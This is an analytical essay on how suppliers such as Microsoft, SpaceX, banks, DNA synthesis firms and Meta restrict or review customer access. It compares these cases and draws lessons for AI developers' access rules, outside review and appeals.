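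### Critics who thought it did too little

Human Rights Watch and other groups asked Microsoft to re-examine all its contracts with the Israeli military and other Israeli authorities, and to suspend anything that contributed to abuses. In a later joint letter, described by Access Now in *Microsoft*, five organisations called on the company to publish its review's findings. The June 2026 summary disclosed little of what they had asked for. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* pointed out that nobody had examined the contents of the military data and that Microsoft did not mention staff departures at its Israeli branch. KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026) reported that protest organisers were still demanding in August 2026 that Microsoft cut its ties to the Israeli military.

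Some shareholders complained in a document on Microsoft's investor site that the company had acted only after persistent press coverage and protests. They concluded that its own human rights checks must have failed. The failed review in May 2025 strongly supports their conclusion.

Microsoft's rule against mass surveillance does not justify the demand for a complete break with the Israeli military, because that rule is no reason to stop supplying email or protection against hackers. Microsoft could still refuse to have the military as a customer at all, but it would have to defend that decision on other grounds.

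### How Microsoft's decision does on the five questions

Microsoft's reason is the best part of its case, because the surveillance affected people who had never dealt with the company. Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank also cannot vote in Israel's national elections, so Luckey's argument that elected officials should make these decisions is weaker here than it was against Anthropic's limit on surveillance of Americans. The ministry may think the security benefit outweighs the harm, but it can understand why a supplier would refuse to take part.

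Microsoft does less well on prior publication, since it had written down only part of the rule it relied on.

Microsoft's dealings with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) may be the best test of whether it applies its rule against mass surveillance evenly. Windows Central's *Microsoft Azure data usage by ICE triples* quotes Microsoft as saying that its approach is "consistent globally" and that it prohibits mass surveillance of civilian populations. Microsoft reportedly said in December 2025 that it had no current contracts supporting immigration enforcement. The next month it confirmed that it had contracts with ICE and the Department of Homeland Security, but no AI contracts "tied specifically to enforcement activities". It did not believe that ICE was conducting mass surveillance. That may be true, but in May 2025 Microsoft was also satisfied with Israel's conduct, and it has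 promised not to look at the data that would show whether ICE is complying.

Review was weak. Covington was an outside firm, but Microsoft hired it, made the decision and chose what to publish. The ministry did get a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms, but it's unclear whether this was before or after Microsoft disabled them.

The unit had alternatives to Microsoft. According to the Guardian report excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel/OPT*, it appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, and intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented. Israel Hayom's *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* (2025) predicted that intelligence analysis would become temporarily less efficient but would not be paralyzed,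 and an Israeli official told the Associated Press that there was no operational damage.

### Starlink in Ukraine

Ukraine had far fewer alternatives. On the day Russia invaded in February 2022, a cyberattack disabled many of the modems that connected Ukrainian users to the satellite company Viasat. Musk switched on Starlink two days later at a Ukrainian minister's request, and it soon carried much of the army's communication at the front. SpaceX donated some of the equipment and service, and the United States, Poland and others paid for much of the rest.

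The best-known dispute is about Crimea, which Russia has occupied since 2014. In September 2022 Ukraine sent explosive sea drones guided through Starlink towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol. The drones lost their connection near the coast and the attack failed. Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography *Elon Musk* that Musk had secretly told engineers to turn off coverage within 100 kilometres of Crimea. Musk replied that the area had never had coverage. He said he had refused an emergency request to activate it, because SpaceX would have been "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". Isaacson then corrected his account and accepted that the Ukrainians had wrongly believed coverage extended to Crimea.

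Both men therefore agree that Ukraine asked for coverage, that Musk refused, and that he feared a Russian escalation, possibly a nuclear one. Musk later added that American sanctions on Crimea prevented SpaceX from offering service there without the government's approval, and that he would have obeyed an order from the president. The sanctions were real, but Musk first explained his refusal by his own view of the war. Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser to Ukraine's president, blamed him for civilian deaths from missiles that the surviving ships later fired.

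The facts about Kherson, a southern region that Ukraine was retaking that autumn, are less certain. The Financial Times reported in October 2022 that Ukrainian troops had lost their Starlink connections along the front, which is good evidence from the time that there were outages, but the cause is disputed. Reuters reported in July 2025, citing three people familiar with the order, that Musk had told a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson. Staff then reportedly deactivated at least 100 terminals, and a Ukrainian attempt to surround Russian troops at the town of Beryslav stalled. SpaceX called the reporting inaccurate.

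At least some outages may have a more innocent explanation. SpaceX blocked Starlink in Russian-held areas to keep Russian troops from using it, and advancing Ukrainians may have entered areas where the company had not yet turned service on. But that would not explain an order to turn off working terminals. Three anonymous sources describe the same order, which is fairly good evidence that it was given, though SpaceX has released no records that could confirm or refute their accounts.

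In February 2023, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said publicly that Ukraine could use Starlink for military communications, but that SpaceX had never intended it for "offensive purposes" such as controlling drones. She said the company had taken steps to limit such uses but did not describe them.

Shotwell's distinction is hard to apply, because an army uses the same connection to call an ambulance and to direct artillery. She also drew it a year into the war. SpaceX did state in its standard terms that it had not designed Starlink for use with weapons, but that sentence appeared in a passage on export controls, and a Ukrainian commander could not have learned from it where the signal stopped.

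SpaceX does much worse than Microsoft on the five questions. Musk's unwillingness to help with an attack is a reason others can respect. But his estimate of how Russia would respond was a judgement about war and diplomacy, and running a satellite company gave him no special authority on either. SpaceX published no coverage rule beforehand, and nobody outside the company could review his decisions. Without a record of which requests SpaceX granted and refused, it's impossible to tell whether he applied a consistent standard. No other network could have replaced Starlink in time.

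### Why the timing changes the seller's power

A navy that knows in advance that its connection will stop 100 kilometres from the coast can fit its drones with another radio link or choose a different target. If it finds out when the drones are already at sea, it loses them. The restriction costs the seller about as little in both cases, but the customer loses much more in the second. Economists call this a hold-up problem. Once a customer has built its plans around one supplier, the supplier can demand things it could not have obtained before the sale.

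Timing also changes what the seller decides. A limit written in advance covers a type of use, such as mass surveillance. A seller who decides during an operation can determine whether a particular attack goes ahead that night, and may know little about the military situation. Hegseth's complaint about a supplier's veto fits Musk in 2022 much better than Amodei, because Anthropic could not switch off Claude Gov after delivering it. The D.C. Circuit's concern about suppliers who keep control of a product also fits a satellite network better than a model that the Pentagon tests and installs itself.

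Refusing to extend a service is less serious than withdrawing it. If Musk's account of Crimea is accurate, he declined to extend Starlink's coverage, and Ukraine's strongest complaint is that nobody had told its navy where the coverage ended. His conduct in Kherson was more serious if Reuters is right that he cut off soldiers who were relying on the service.

Enforcing an existing rule late is also different from making a new one. Microsoft could not have objected in 2022 to a use it had not yet discovered, and a customer who hides a breach has little right to complain if the supplier discovers it at a bad time. This defence would be stronger if Microsoft had written the rule more clearly.

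### Terms that would protect the customer

The simplest protection is a contract that lists the permitted uses and, for a satellite service, the coverage area. The seller could change these terms only at renewal or with the customer's agreement. It could decline to renew, but would have to give the customer enough notice to switch, which could mean many months for a military customer as dependent as the Pentagon was on Claude. During that time, the seller would keep the service running and let the customer retrieve its data.

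Microsoft's acceptable use policy already contains a weaker version of this. The company promises to suspend a service only as far as reasonably necessary, and to give reasonable notice unless it believes it must act immediately. The code for AI services offers customers less protection, because those who break it may lose access at Microsoft's "sole discretion".

A guarantee of six more months of service could also lead to many deaths if an army is using the service to choose unlawful targets. The contract would therefore need an exception that lets the seller suspend the specific service involved in serious and unlawful harm to other people. The seller would have to give written reasons, and an arbitrator with a security clearance would review the decision within days. The two sides would often disagree about what was unlawful, but the arbitrator rather than the seller's chief executive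 would settle the dispute.

Advance notice also makes a restriction less effective. The Guardian's article and Microsoft's public announcement of a review gave Unit 8200 several weeks' warning, which it apparently used to move the recordings. Microsoft failed if its aim was to end the surveillance, but the warning did no harm if the company only wanted to stop taking part.

The Pentagon eventually bought some of this protection for Ukraine. In June 2023 it confirmed that it had a contract with SpaceX for Starlink service there, but kept the terms secret. The New York Times reported that the deal covered 400 to 500 new terminals and let the Pentagon decide where in Ukraine they would work. The Pentagon thus dealt with an unpredictable supplier by negotiating for control, without declaring SpaceX a security risk. But the reported deal did not cover the tens of thousands of other terminals Ukraine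 was using.

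## Banks that refuse lawful businesses, and laws that require them to serve

The Pentagon could bargain with SpaceX because it is a huge customer backed by a government. A gun shop that loses its bank account has much less leverage, and it will struggle to pay staff or take card payments until another bank accepts it. Several American states have passed laws that limit banks' freedom to turn away lawful businesses, and federal officials have tried to do the same.

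### Which customers the banks refused

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, examined the nine largest. In preliminary findings, the OCC (2025) reported that between 2020 and 2023 these banks had restricted services to whole industries, by refusing them or requiring extra review first. Most limited their dealings with Arctic oil projects, coal and private prisons. Several restricted gun makers or retailers, and some had similar policies on payday lenders, tobacco, adult entertainment, digital assets and political campaigns.

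The banks tied their limits on Arctic oil to climate commitments, objected to payday lenders' aggressive debt collection, and often cited financial crime when they restricted digital assets. But they also repeatedly cited their own reputations, and one bank singled out sectors under "heightened media, activist, or political scrutiny". A bank has a real interest in its reputation, as a drug maker does, but a coal company can obey every law, repay every loan and still lose its bank because protesters dislike it.

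The OCC's full report followed in October 2026. Brown (2026), in *Top regulator says big banks rejected customers over politics*, describes some of its cases. PNC declined a credit line to a media company after employees objected to its conservative owners. Capital One turned away a gun rights organisation and groups that supported abortion rights. JPMorgan Chase repeatedly refused services to a conservative retailer, and employees later removed references to the retailer's politics from internal records. Bank of America tried to win back a private prison company after Trump returned to office, although the reputational risks had hardly changed.

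The OCC's report is good evidence that some banks discriminated, but not that they did so often. Jonathan Gould, who heads the agency, called it "irrefutable evidence" that banks had discriminated. According to *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026), the agency reviewed nearly 100,000 complaints and about 420,000 pages of bank documents but could not say how widespread the practice was. Some cases were also ambiguous. TD Bank raised concerns about an anti-immigration group's views while considering it for a loan, but the group withdrew because it did not qualify.

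Adam Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown University, had dismissed the preliminary findings as a "nothing burger". Banking Dive quoted his argument that they showed only extra review, not refusals, and that the banks' conduct was "100% legal". The October cases did include refusals, but his legal point still largely holds because federal law bars lenders from discriminating by race or religion but not by political opinion.

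In 2018 Citigroup went further than refusing customers. It told retailers that used its services to sell guns only to people who had passed a background check, and to place restrictions on sales to anyone under 21. Federal law was looser on both points. Citigroup used its leverage to fill what it saw as a gap in the law, as Amodei later did with surveillance. But Anthropic's limits cover only what a customer does with Claude, while Citigroup's policy covered all of a retailer's gun sales, including those Citigroup's money didn't pay for. Citigroup dropped the policy in 2025.

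When several companies handle a payment, the seller may not know which of them objected. In July 2025 Valve, which runs the online game store Steam, removed many adult games and said its payment processors had cited card network rules. Mastercard replied that it had not reviewed any game and that it allowed all lawful purchases. Valve answered that the processors had pointed to a Mastercard rule about damage to Mastercard's brand, so a game's author had no obvious place to appeal.

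### Nigel Farage's account at Coutts

In 2023 Coutts, a British private bank owned by NatWest, decided to close the accounts of Nigel Farage, the politician who campaigned for Brexit. The BBC reported that he no longer met the bank's wealth requirements. Farage then used data protection law to obtain the bank's internal file on him. In it, a committee had written that his public views were "at odds with our position as an inclusive organisation". The committee had also discussed his mortgage, because he would be a less valuable customer when it ended, which was about to happen.

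Alison Rose, NatWest's chief executive, resigned after admitting that she had been the BBC's source. NatWest hired the law firm Travers Smith to investigate. The firm concluded that the closure of Farage's account was lawful and happened mainly because the account was losing money, but that his views were also a factor. Farage called the review a whitewash. NatWest apologised and settled with him in 2025.

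Coutts probably had both motives, but listing them does not show which one led it to close the account. A better test is whether it would have closed the account of someone with the same finances and uncontroversial opinions. Outsiders could apply the same test to Anthropic's ownership rule, which also has several reasons behind it.

Farage could make his case only because he obtained the bank's file on him through a data request. British or European applicants whom OpenAI turns away from its cybersecurity programme could try a similar request, though OpenAI might lawfully withhold some details. Britain now requires banks to give most new customers 90 days' notice and an explanation before closing an account.

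### Refusals that a government wanted

Sometimes a bank refuses a customer because it thinks a regulator wants it to. In Operation Choke Point, which began in 2013, the US Justice Department subpoenaed more than 50 banks and payment processors to find those that helped dishonest merchants take money from people's accounts. The department was pursuing real fraud, but the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises banks, had published a list of high-risk merchants that included gun sellers and payday lenders as well as Ponzi schemes. A cautious bank could decide that it was cheaper to drop all of them than to check each one.

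Trump later cited the operation as a "systemic means" of pushing banks away from lawful industries. The FDIC's inspector general had found in 2015 that the agency's part in it was inconsequential, though its examiners had not always followed written policy. Gould has made a similar accusation about the treatment of digital assets under President Biden. In the OCC's *Comptroller Issues Statement on Congressional Debanking Report* (2025), he endorsed a report by the Republican staff of a House committee, which is not a neutral source.

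The Supreme Court considered such pressure in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo regulated insurers and banks in New York. The National Rifle Association alleged that, after a school shooting in Florida, she told an insurer it could avoid liability for unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. She also sent insurers and banks letters urging them to consider the reputational risk of such customers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024), the court held unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment. Vullo could criticise the NRA and try to persuade companies to stop doing business with it, but she could not threaten them to punish its advocacy.

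The court asked whether someone could reasonably understand Vullo's conduct as a threat. Relevant factors included her tone, her power over the company, whether the company felt threatened, and whether she mentioned consequences. Justice Sotomayor wrote that an official "cannot do indirectly what she is barred from doing directly" (quoted in First Amendment Encyclopedia's *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*). The NRA still had to prove its allegations, and in 2025 an appeals court ruled that Vullo was immune from the claim because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

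The ruling protects speech, so it would not stop officials from asking OpenAI to keep a hacking tool away from suspected criminals, but it would matter if they asked OpenAI to drop an advocacy group. Without published criteria, though, a group left off the White House's list of trusted partners would have struggled to show that its politics were a factor. A developer that turns someone away under official pressure also has a weaker claim to a private seller's freedom to choose its customers, because the choice isn't really its own.

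### What fair access rules still let a bank refuse

American law generally lets a seller choose its customers, as *Colgate* held. In January 2021, in the last days of Trump's first term, the OCC tried to narrow that freedom for large banks. Its rule, *Fair Access to Financial Services* (2021), covered banks with more than about $100 billion in assets. According to Mondaq's *OCC Adopts Rule to Ensure Fair Access to Financial Services*, these banks would have had to offer their services on "proportionally equal terms" and could have refused someone only for failing "quantitative, impartial risk-based standards" set in advance. They also could not have coordinated refusals with each other.

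A bank could still have rejected a gun maker that was unlikely to repay a loan or whose particular risks it could not manage, but not because it disapproved of guns. The OCC said banks had to "do their homework and be able to show their work". A bank could also have chosen not to offer a service to any customer.

The OCC counted about 31,000 comments against the proposal and 4,200 in favour, though one organisation had collected some 28,000 form letters. It finished the rule ten days after comments closed, a pace that American Banker's *OCC finalizes rule punishing banks that cut service to certain sectors* (2021) called "breakneck". The Biden administration put the rule on hold, as Covington's *Executive Order Raises Temperature on Debanking Issues* (2025) recounts, and it never took effect.

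Some states then passed laws against such refusals. Florida's 2023 law bars banks from refusing customers over their politics, religion or line of business. It uses much the same quantitative standard, so a bank may still refuse on measurable financial grounds, but a US Treasury official warned in 2024 that the law could obstruct checks for money laundering, which depend partly on judgement. Tennessee and Idaho have passed similar laws for large banks. Texas instead set a condition on state contracts. Since 2021, companies seeking larger ones have had to confirm that they do not discriminate against the gun industry. As with the Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause, a company can avoid the condition by forgoing the contract.

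The White House's *Executive Order 14331* (August 2025) told regulators to act against refusals based on a customer's political or religious beliefs, or on lawful business that the bank "disagrees with or disfavors for political reasons". Under the order, banks should decide through "individualized, objective, and risk-based analyses". They can still refuse customers over poor credit or suspected crime, and their analyses need not be quantitative. It is less clear whether a bank may refuse a coal company, because the bank may think coal is a bad long-term investment as well as bad for the climate. The order does not give rejected customers a right to sue.

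The OCC and the FDIC then barred their staff from criticising a bank over reputational risk or pressing it to drop a customer because of the customer's views (Federal Register, 2026). The rule has been in force since June. Staff may still object to credit risk, weak security or money laundering, but not as a pretext. The agencies say signs of a pretext include a poorly supported reason, different treatment of similar parties, and the total exclusion of a group whose members are unlikely to all pose that much risk. These signs are also good tests of whether a private company's refusal is a pretext.

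The rule binds only the agencies. Some commenters wanted it to stop banks from refusing customers on their own initiative, but the agencies said this was outside the rule's scope. Others thought the rule already went too far. *Comment on Proposed Rule*, from the consumer group Public Citizen, argued that examiners should be free to consider every risk to a bank.

Federal law therefore still contains no general duty to serve, though Gould is considering further rules for the largest banks. The OCC already counts politicised refusals against a bank when it reviews certain licence applications and rates the bank's service to its community. It is using its supervisory power to influence whom banks serve, as Trump accused examiners of doing to drive gun makers away. Mondaq's *OCC Releases Preliminary Findings from Debanking Investigation*, written by lawyers, warned that banks could later be punished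 for following today's regulatory demands.

### The older duty of common carriers

English courts long ago required innkeepers, ferrymen and carriers of goods to serve any traveller who could pay. American lawmakers later applied the same duty to railways and telephone companies. These businesses usually offered their service to the public, and their customers had few alternatives. Many also depended on a public privilege, such as the right to lay track across other people's land.

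The duty still allowed a railway to turn away a passenger who would not pay or behave, and to refuse freight that might explode. But the railway could not refuse a farmer's grain because of his politics, or charge him more than his neighbour for the same service.

Banks fit this model only partly. They hold public charters, benefit from deposit insurance and have access to the central bank's payment systems. But a lender has to assess each borrower, while a railway needs to know little about a passenger beyond whether they have paid the fare. A duty to serve is therefore easier to justify for a basic account than for a loan.

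### A duty to serve for frontier models

Anthropic and OpenAI sell their ordinary models to almost anyone in a supported region, much as a railway offers its service to the public. Anthropic approves each Mythos customer, so the comparison doesn't apply to that model. Neither company holds a public privilege comparable to a bank's charter.

AI customers also have more alternatives than bank customers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell leading models, and Moonshot's are close behind. A business that uses a model to summarise emails can probably switch in an afternoon. One that has built and tested a complicated product around Claude may need much longer, as the Pentagon did. But a rejected customer can still run an open-weight model on its own computers, and a gun shop rejected by banks has no equivalent option.

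The case for a general duty to serve depends on whether a customer refused by one supplier would also be refused by others. This can happen even when there are many suppliers. The United States has thousands of banks, yet the largest ones restricted many of the same industries. Most AI customers refused by one developer would not currently be refused by the others, so the case for such a duty is weak. It would be stronger if the leading developers began to exclude the same lawful customers.

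Such a duty could leave most safety rules in place. Anthropic could refuse to help anyone write malware, as a railway can refuse to carry explosives. It could keep its ban on erotic chats, since the OCC's 2021 rule did not oblige a bank to offer any particular service. Even the two military limits might survive if Anthropic applied them to every customer, because a duty to serve mainly concerns which customers a company accepts rather than what it sells. Lawmakers would still have to watch for limits written to exclude one group, such as a ban on using Claude to advertise guns.

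Access restrictions would be harder to keep. If the law required individual decisions, Anthropic would need evidence against the logistics firm in Singapore beyond its Chinese ownership. The ban on building competing models would also be hard to defend under a clause like one in the OCC's original proposal, which would have stopped a bank from refusing a customer in order to benefit a business in which the bank had a financial interest.

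A strictly quantitative standard would work badly for AI. A bank can estimate defaults from millions of past loans, but Anthropic has no similar record for calculating the chance that a biology customer will make a weapon. It would have to sell anyway or invent a number. The executive order's standard is more workable because Anthropic could cite tests of what the model can do and specific facts about the applicant.

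Someone would also have to check the refusals. The OCC already supervised the nine banks it investigated, but after more than a year it still could not say how often they had discriminated. No American agency supervises AI developers' sales in the same way. JPMorgan's altered records also show that a company under investigation may not keep an honest account of its reasons.

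## DNA suppliers and Meta's Oversight Board: shared rules and outside review

The American banks judged their own refusals until a regulator investigated them. Other companies have accepted a check on their restrictions before any law required one. Suppliers of synthetic DNA agreed on common rules for screening orders. Meta set up a board of outsiders that can overrule its decisions about individual posts on Facebook and Instagram. An AI developer could borrow from either arrangement, though each has gaps.

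### A common test for DNA orders

Laboratories buy custom-made DNA by sending a supplier the sequence they want. Nearly all of them want it for ordinary research, but someone could try to order part of a dangerous virus. In 2006 a Guardian reporter bought a segment of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a London flat, according to the research consortium EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). One segment is not nearly enough to make a working virus, but the purchase showed how little some suppliers checked orders.

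In 2009 five suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and adopted a common protocol. Each member compares the complete sequence of every gene order with a database of regulated pathogens that the consortium developed, and with at least one international sequence database, according to Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*. Members also screen the customer, because a vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order a sequence that an unknown buyer should not have.

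A customer therefore faces roughly the same test at every member supplier. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, each set their own conditions for vetted access to their strongest hacking tools, so a security tester can pass at one company and fail at the other without learning why. A shared test is also better evidence that a rule is based on danger, because a supplier can't easily use it to favour its friends. This evidence isn't conclusive, since large suppliers may all benefit from rules that small ones find expensive.

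The protocol carries less antitrust risk than a joint blacklist would, because it sets the checks but lets each supplier decide which customers to serve. Damon Terrill, a lawyer at the founding member Integrated DNA Technologies, said in IGSC's *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* that the founders had consulted the FBI and other federal departments for more than three years.

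The consortium is weaker on enforcement. Before joining, a supplier has to show that it can screen orders, but EBRC found that the consortium doesn't require a retest afterwards. A member could let its checks slip to save money, and its customers would probably never notice. The protocol also tells suppliers how to screen, but it doesn't give customers an independent tribunal if a supplier wrongly turns them away.

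### Suppliers that do not join

The five founders claimed 80 percent of the market, as European Biotechnology Science and Industry News reported in *Gene synthesis companies establish measures to counter bioterrorism* (2009). By 2022 the consortium had 23 members. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American think tank AEI, says it has most of the world's gene synthesis capacity. That description is vaguer and refers to capacity instead of sales, so it doesn't show whether the consortium's share has fallen.

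Screening 80 percent of orders removes less than 80 percent of the danger, because an honest laboratory buys from whichever supplier is convenient, while someone with bad intentions has a reason to look for one that doesn't check. Some suppliers outside the consortium may screen as carefully as its members. But the consortium can only invite the others to join, and a supplier that skips the checks saves money and can deliver faster. Some laboratories also own benchtop machines that make DNA, so they don't need to order it.

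AI developers would have the same problem if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed on a standard for selling hacking tools. A criminal could still use a model from a developer outside the agreement, or run an open-weight model. But an AI developer outside the agreement may be selling a weaker model, whereas a DNA supplier outside the consortium can sell the same sequence as a member. An AI standard could therefore do more good than the DNA one, as long as the companies that signed it kept their lead in capability.

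### From voluntary guidance to funding conditions

The US government issued its own voluntary screening guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023. President Biden then made screening a condition of federal funding. Under the White House's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (OSTP, April 2024), researchers with federal funding would have to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened. The framework also covered benchtop DNA synthesis machines.

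This approach pressured suppliers outside the consortium without regulating them directly, because a supplier that refused to screen would lose every customer with a federal grant. It did not cover private companies spending their own money. *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, asked Congress to clarify its support for extending the requirements beyond federally funded work and to write the funding conditions into law.

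The framework didn't last long enough to show whether it would work. On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. They missed that deadline, and the Congressional Research Service could find no replacement as of July 2026, according to Legis1, a site that covers legislation. In September the page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, run by the federal health preparedness office (ASPR), still had a notice that an update would follow once a new framework was available. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), Trump's order canceled the funding requirements and left it unclear what would come next.

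Pressure for a law has since grown. In June 2026, scientists, technologists, security experts and former White House officials signed an open letter, which GEN reported in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* argued that Congress only needed to codify what responsible suppliers already do. Foreign suppliers, including Chinese ones, would then have to screen to sell to American customers. This is a good argument because access to a large market is one of the few ways to influence a company that doesn't want to join a voluntary group.

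The consortium gave legislators a working model, but after 17 years they have not made it binding on every supplier. Amodei defended Anthropic's surveillance limit as something to keep until Congress acted. The DNA suppliers' experience suggests that a temporary private rule may have to last a long time, even when hardly anyone objects to its aim. Such a rule therefore needs some way to correct mistakes.

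### How Meta's Oversight Board works

Meta's Oversight Board is designed to correct mistakes. Since 2020 it has heard appeals against Meta's decisions and told the company whether to restore or remove particular posts. Buchanan and Keohane wanted outsiders to be able to hold an institution to account, and the board is one of the most developed attempts by a technology company to allow that.

Meta chose the first co-chairs, then chose the other original members with them. Under the Oversight Board's charter (2023), a committee of the board now selects candidates, and trustees formally appoint them. Members serve three-year terms, for at most nine years. The trustees may remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for a content decision. A trust pays the members, and their pay cannot depend on how they rule, but Meta funds the trust and appoints its trustees.

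Under the Oversight Board's bylaws (2025), Meta has seven days to comply with a ruling that a post should stay up or come down, unless complying could break the law. It must also look for identical posts in a similar context and treat them the same way where it has the technical capacity. The board can recommend broader changes, such as rewriting a rule, but Meta may reject them as long as it responds publicly within 60 days.

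Even the binding rulings depend on Meta's promise to follow them. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, a law journal article, points out that the rulings "technically bind no one" and that the board "exists at the whim of its creator". That is legally correct, but the promise still has some force because Meta would find it embarrassing to defy a published ruling from a body it set up.

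Meta also limits what reaches the board. Users cannot appeal decisions about WhatsApp, private messages or items for sale. Meta must give the board basic facts about each case, but may withhold further information that it considers unnecessary or legally sensitive. The board chooses its cases from the appeals it receives.

Two board members wrote that the board has issued more than 200 decisions and 300 recommendations, and that by the board's own count Meta has adopted about 75 percent of the recommendations in whole or in part (Yoshino and Lemos, *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, 2026). Meta reported that it had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025 (Turner, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, 2026). One of them led Meta to tell more users when it had removed a post because of a government's complaint.

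The adoption rate is decent evidence that Meta takes the advice seriously, but it counts partial changes as successes and gives a clearer notice the same weight as a new policy on hate speech. The board also decides very few of the millions of appeals it receives, so its main effect on ordinary users has to come through recommendations, which Meta can reject.

### The ruling on Trump's suspension

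The board's most famous case began on 6 January 2021, when a mob stormed the US Capitol. Donald Trump posted a video and a statement telling the rioters "We love you" and calling them "great patriots". Facebook, as Meta was then called, removed both and blocked him for 24 hours. The next day it extended the block "indefinitely" and for at least two weeks. On 21 January it asked the board whether the block had been right.

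In *Former President Trump's suspension*, the board held that Facebook had been justified in suspending Trump. Both posts broke a published rule against praising people engaged in violence, and the danger of further violence was serious. But Facebook's rules did not include indefinite suspension. They allowed the company to remove a post, suspend an account for a fixed period or disable it permanently. The board therefore gave Facebook six months to choose a penalty consistent with its rules for other users.

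The ruling separates two questions that people often confuse: whether a restriction is justified and whether its terms are clear. Trump's critics could approve of the suspension and still object that nobody, including Trump, could tell what would end it. A company that invents a penalty for one customer can make it as harsh or lenient as it likes, and the customer cannot show that anyone else was treated differently.

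Facebook had also asked the board for advice on suspending political leaders. The board gave some, but refused to choose Trump's penalty. It said that by imposing a vague penalty and then passing the case on, Facebook "seeks to avoid its responsibilities". The board's refusal was sensible, because a reviewer that writes a rule cannot judge it independently. Facebook later set the suspension at two years, and Trump got his accounts back in early 2023.

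The case also revealed facts that outsiders could not have found. Facebook told the board that it gives some prominent accounts an extra internal review before it enforces a rule against them. Its reviewers or software had initially marked 20 pieces of content from Trump's accounts as violations, but the company then decided they were not. These facts gave the board a reason to ask for error rates, though they don't prove favouritism, since the first judgements may have been wrong. Nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI can ask them similar questions about vetted access and expect an answer.

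### The policy changes of January 2025

In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. Meta also dropped some hate speech rules that had protected immigrants and LGBTQ people, and stopped looking proactively for many kinds of violation. It did not consult its Oversight Board, according to Engadget's *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet*. The board complained that Meta had announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", as The A.V. Club reported in *Meta's Oversight Board sounds pretty blindsided by Zuckerberg's fact-check ending decree*.

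Meta had not violated the charter, which lets the company ask for advice on policy but does not require it to. The board mainly checks whether Meta followed its own content policies and values, so Meta can change the outcome of future cases by changing the policies. The board also considers human rights norms, which Meta cannot rewrite, but the board can enforce them through binding orders only one post at a time.

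Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta's Oversight Board to resign in protest* reported that a coalition of more than 250 campaigners, fact-checkers and other advocates urged the board's members to resign together, arguing that Meta had "abandoned any pretense of oversight". The members stayed and later ruled on several cases under the new policies. The Daily Wire, a conservative site that welcomed Meta's changes, reports in *Meta Oversight Board Fumes As Facebook Ends Censorship Initiatives* that the board let Meta keep up some disputed posts about transgender people, ordered it to take down posts with racist slurs, and made 17 recommendations.

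Those rulings are a fair answer to the call to resign, because without the board the slurs would have stayed up. They also show that the board could do little about the larger decision. Zuckerberg had not asked the board before replacing American fact-checkers with Community Notes, which are comments written by users. Meta later asked for its opinion on extending Community Notes to other countries.

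### The board's dependence on Meta's money

Meta has given the board more than $280 million. It cannot take the money back, which protects members from losing their budget over a ruling already made, but it doesn't have to give more. In early 2026 Platformer reported in *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* that Meta had cut the board's budget and told members it might stop funding the board after 2028. Meta's referrals of cases to the board had also slowed.

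In May, Meta added money to keep the board running through 2028. Carozza, one of the co-chairs, announced the funding in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board with Additional Funding*, and MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* put the sum at $13 million. There is no evidence that members have softened a ruling to please Meta, and in June they criticised how it bans accounts. But the board has an obvious reason to be cautious, because it must persuade the company it judges to renew its funding.

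More funders would make the board less dependent on Meta. The board wants to work with other companies, and a source told Engadget that some AI developers had privately signalled interest. But Meta would have to approve changes to the board's governing documents, so the company under review can decide whether its reviewer becomes more independent. By April 2026 Meta had not approved any such changes. Its reluctance is understandable, because it now competes with those AI developers and has shown the board confidential details of how it moderates content.

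### What AI developers could adopt

The DNA suppliers' protocol would be most useful for vetted access. Anthropic and OpenAI could agree on what a security tester has to prove, such as identity, professional purpose and permission to test the systems involved. Each company would still make its own decisions, to limit the antitrust risk. An outside auditor could retest both companies' checks every year, which the DNA consortium does not do. A common standard would be a poor fit for bans on competing models, because the companies share a commercial interest in excluding the same customers.

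Publishing penalties would be even easier, because it would require no new institution. A developer could state how long each kind of suspension lasts and what a customer must do to regain access. This would address the complaint that the board upheld in Trump's case.

Appeals need an outside panel whose decisions the developer promises to follow. OpenAI's Daybreak programme is an obvious place to start, because it removed some users by mistake. A panel could publish its reasons without revealing the security checks. It could probably hear a larger share of complaints than Meta's board does, since far fewer people apply for vetted access than post on Facebook.

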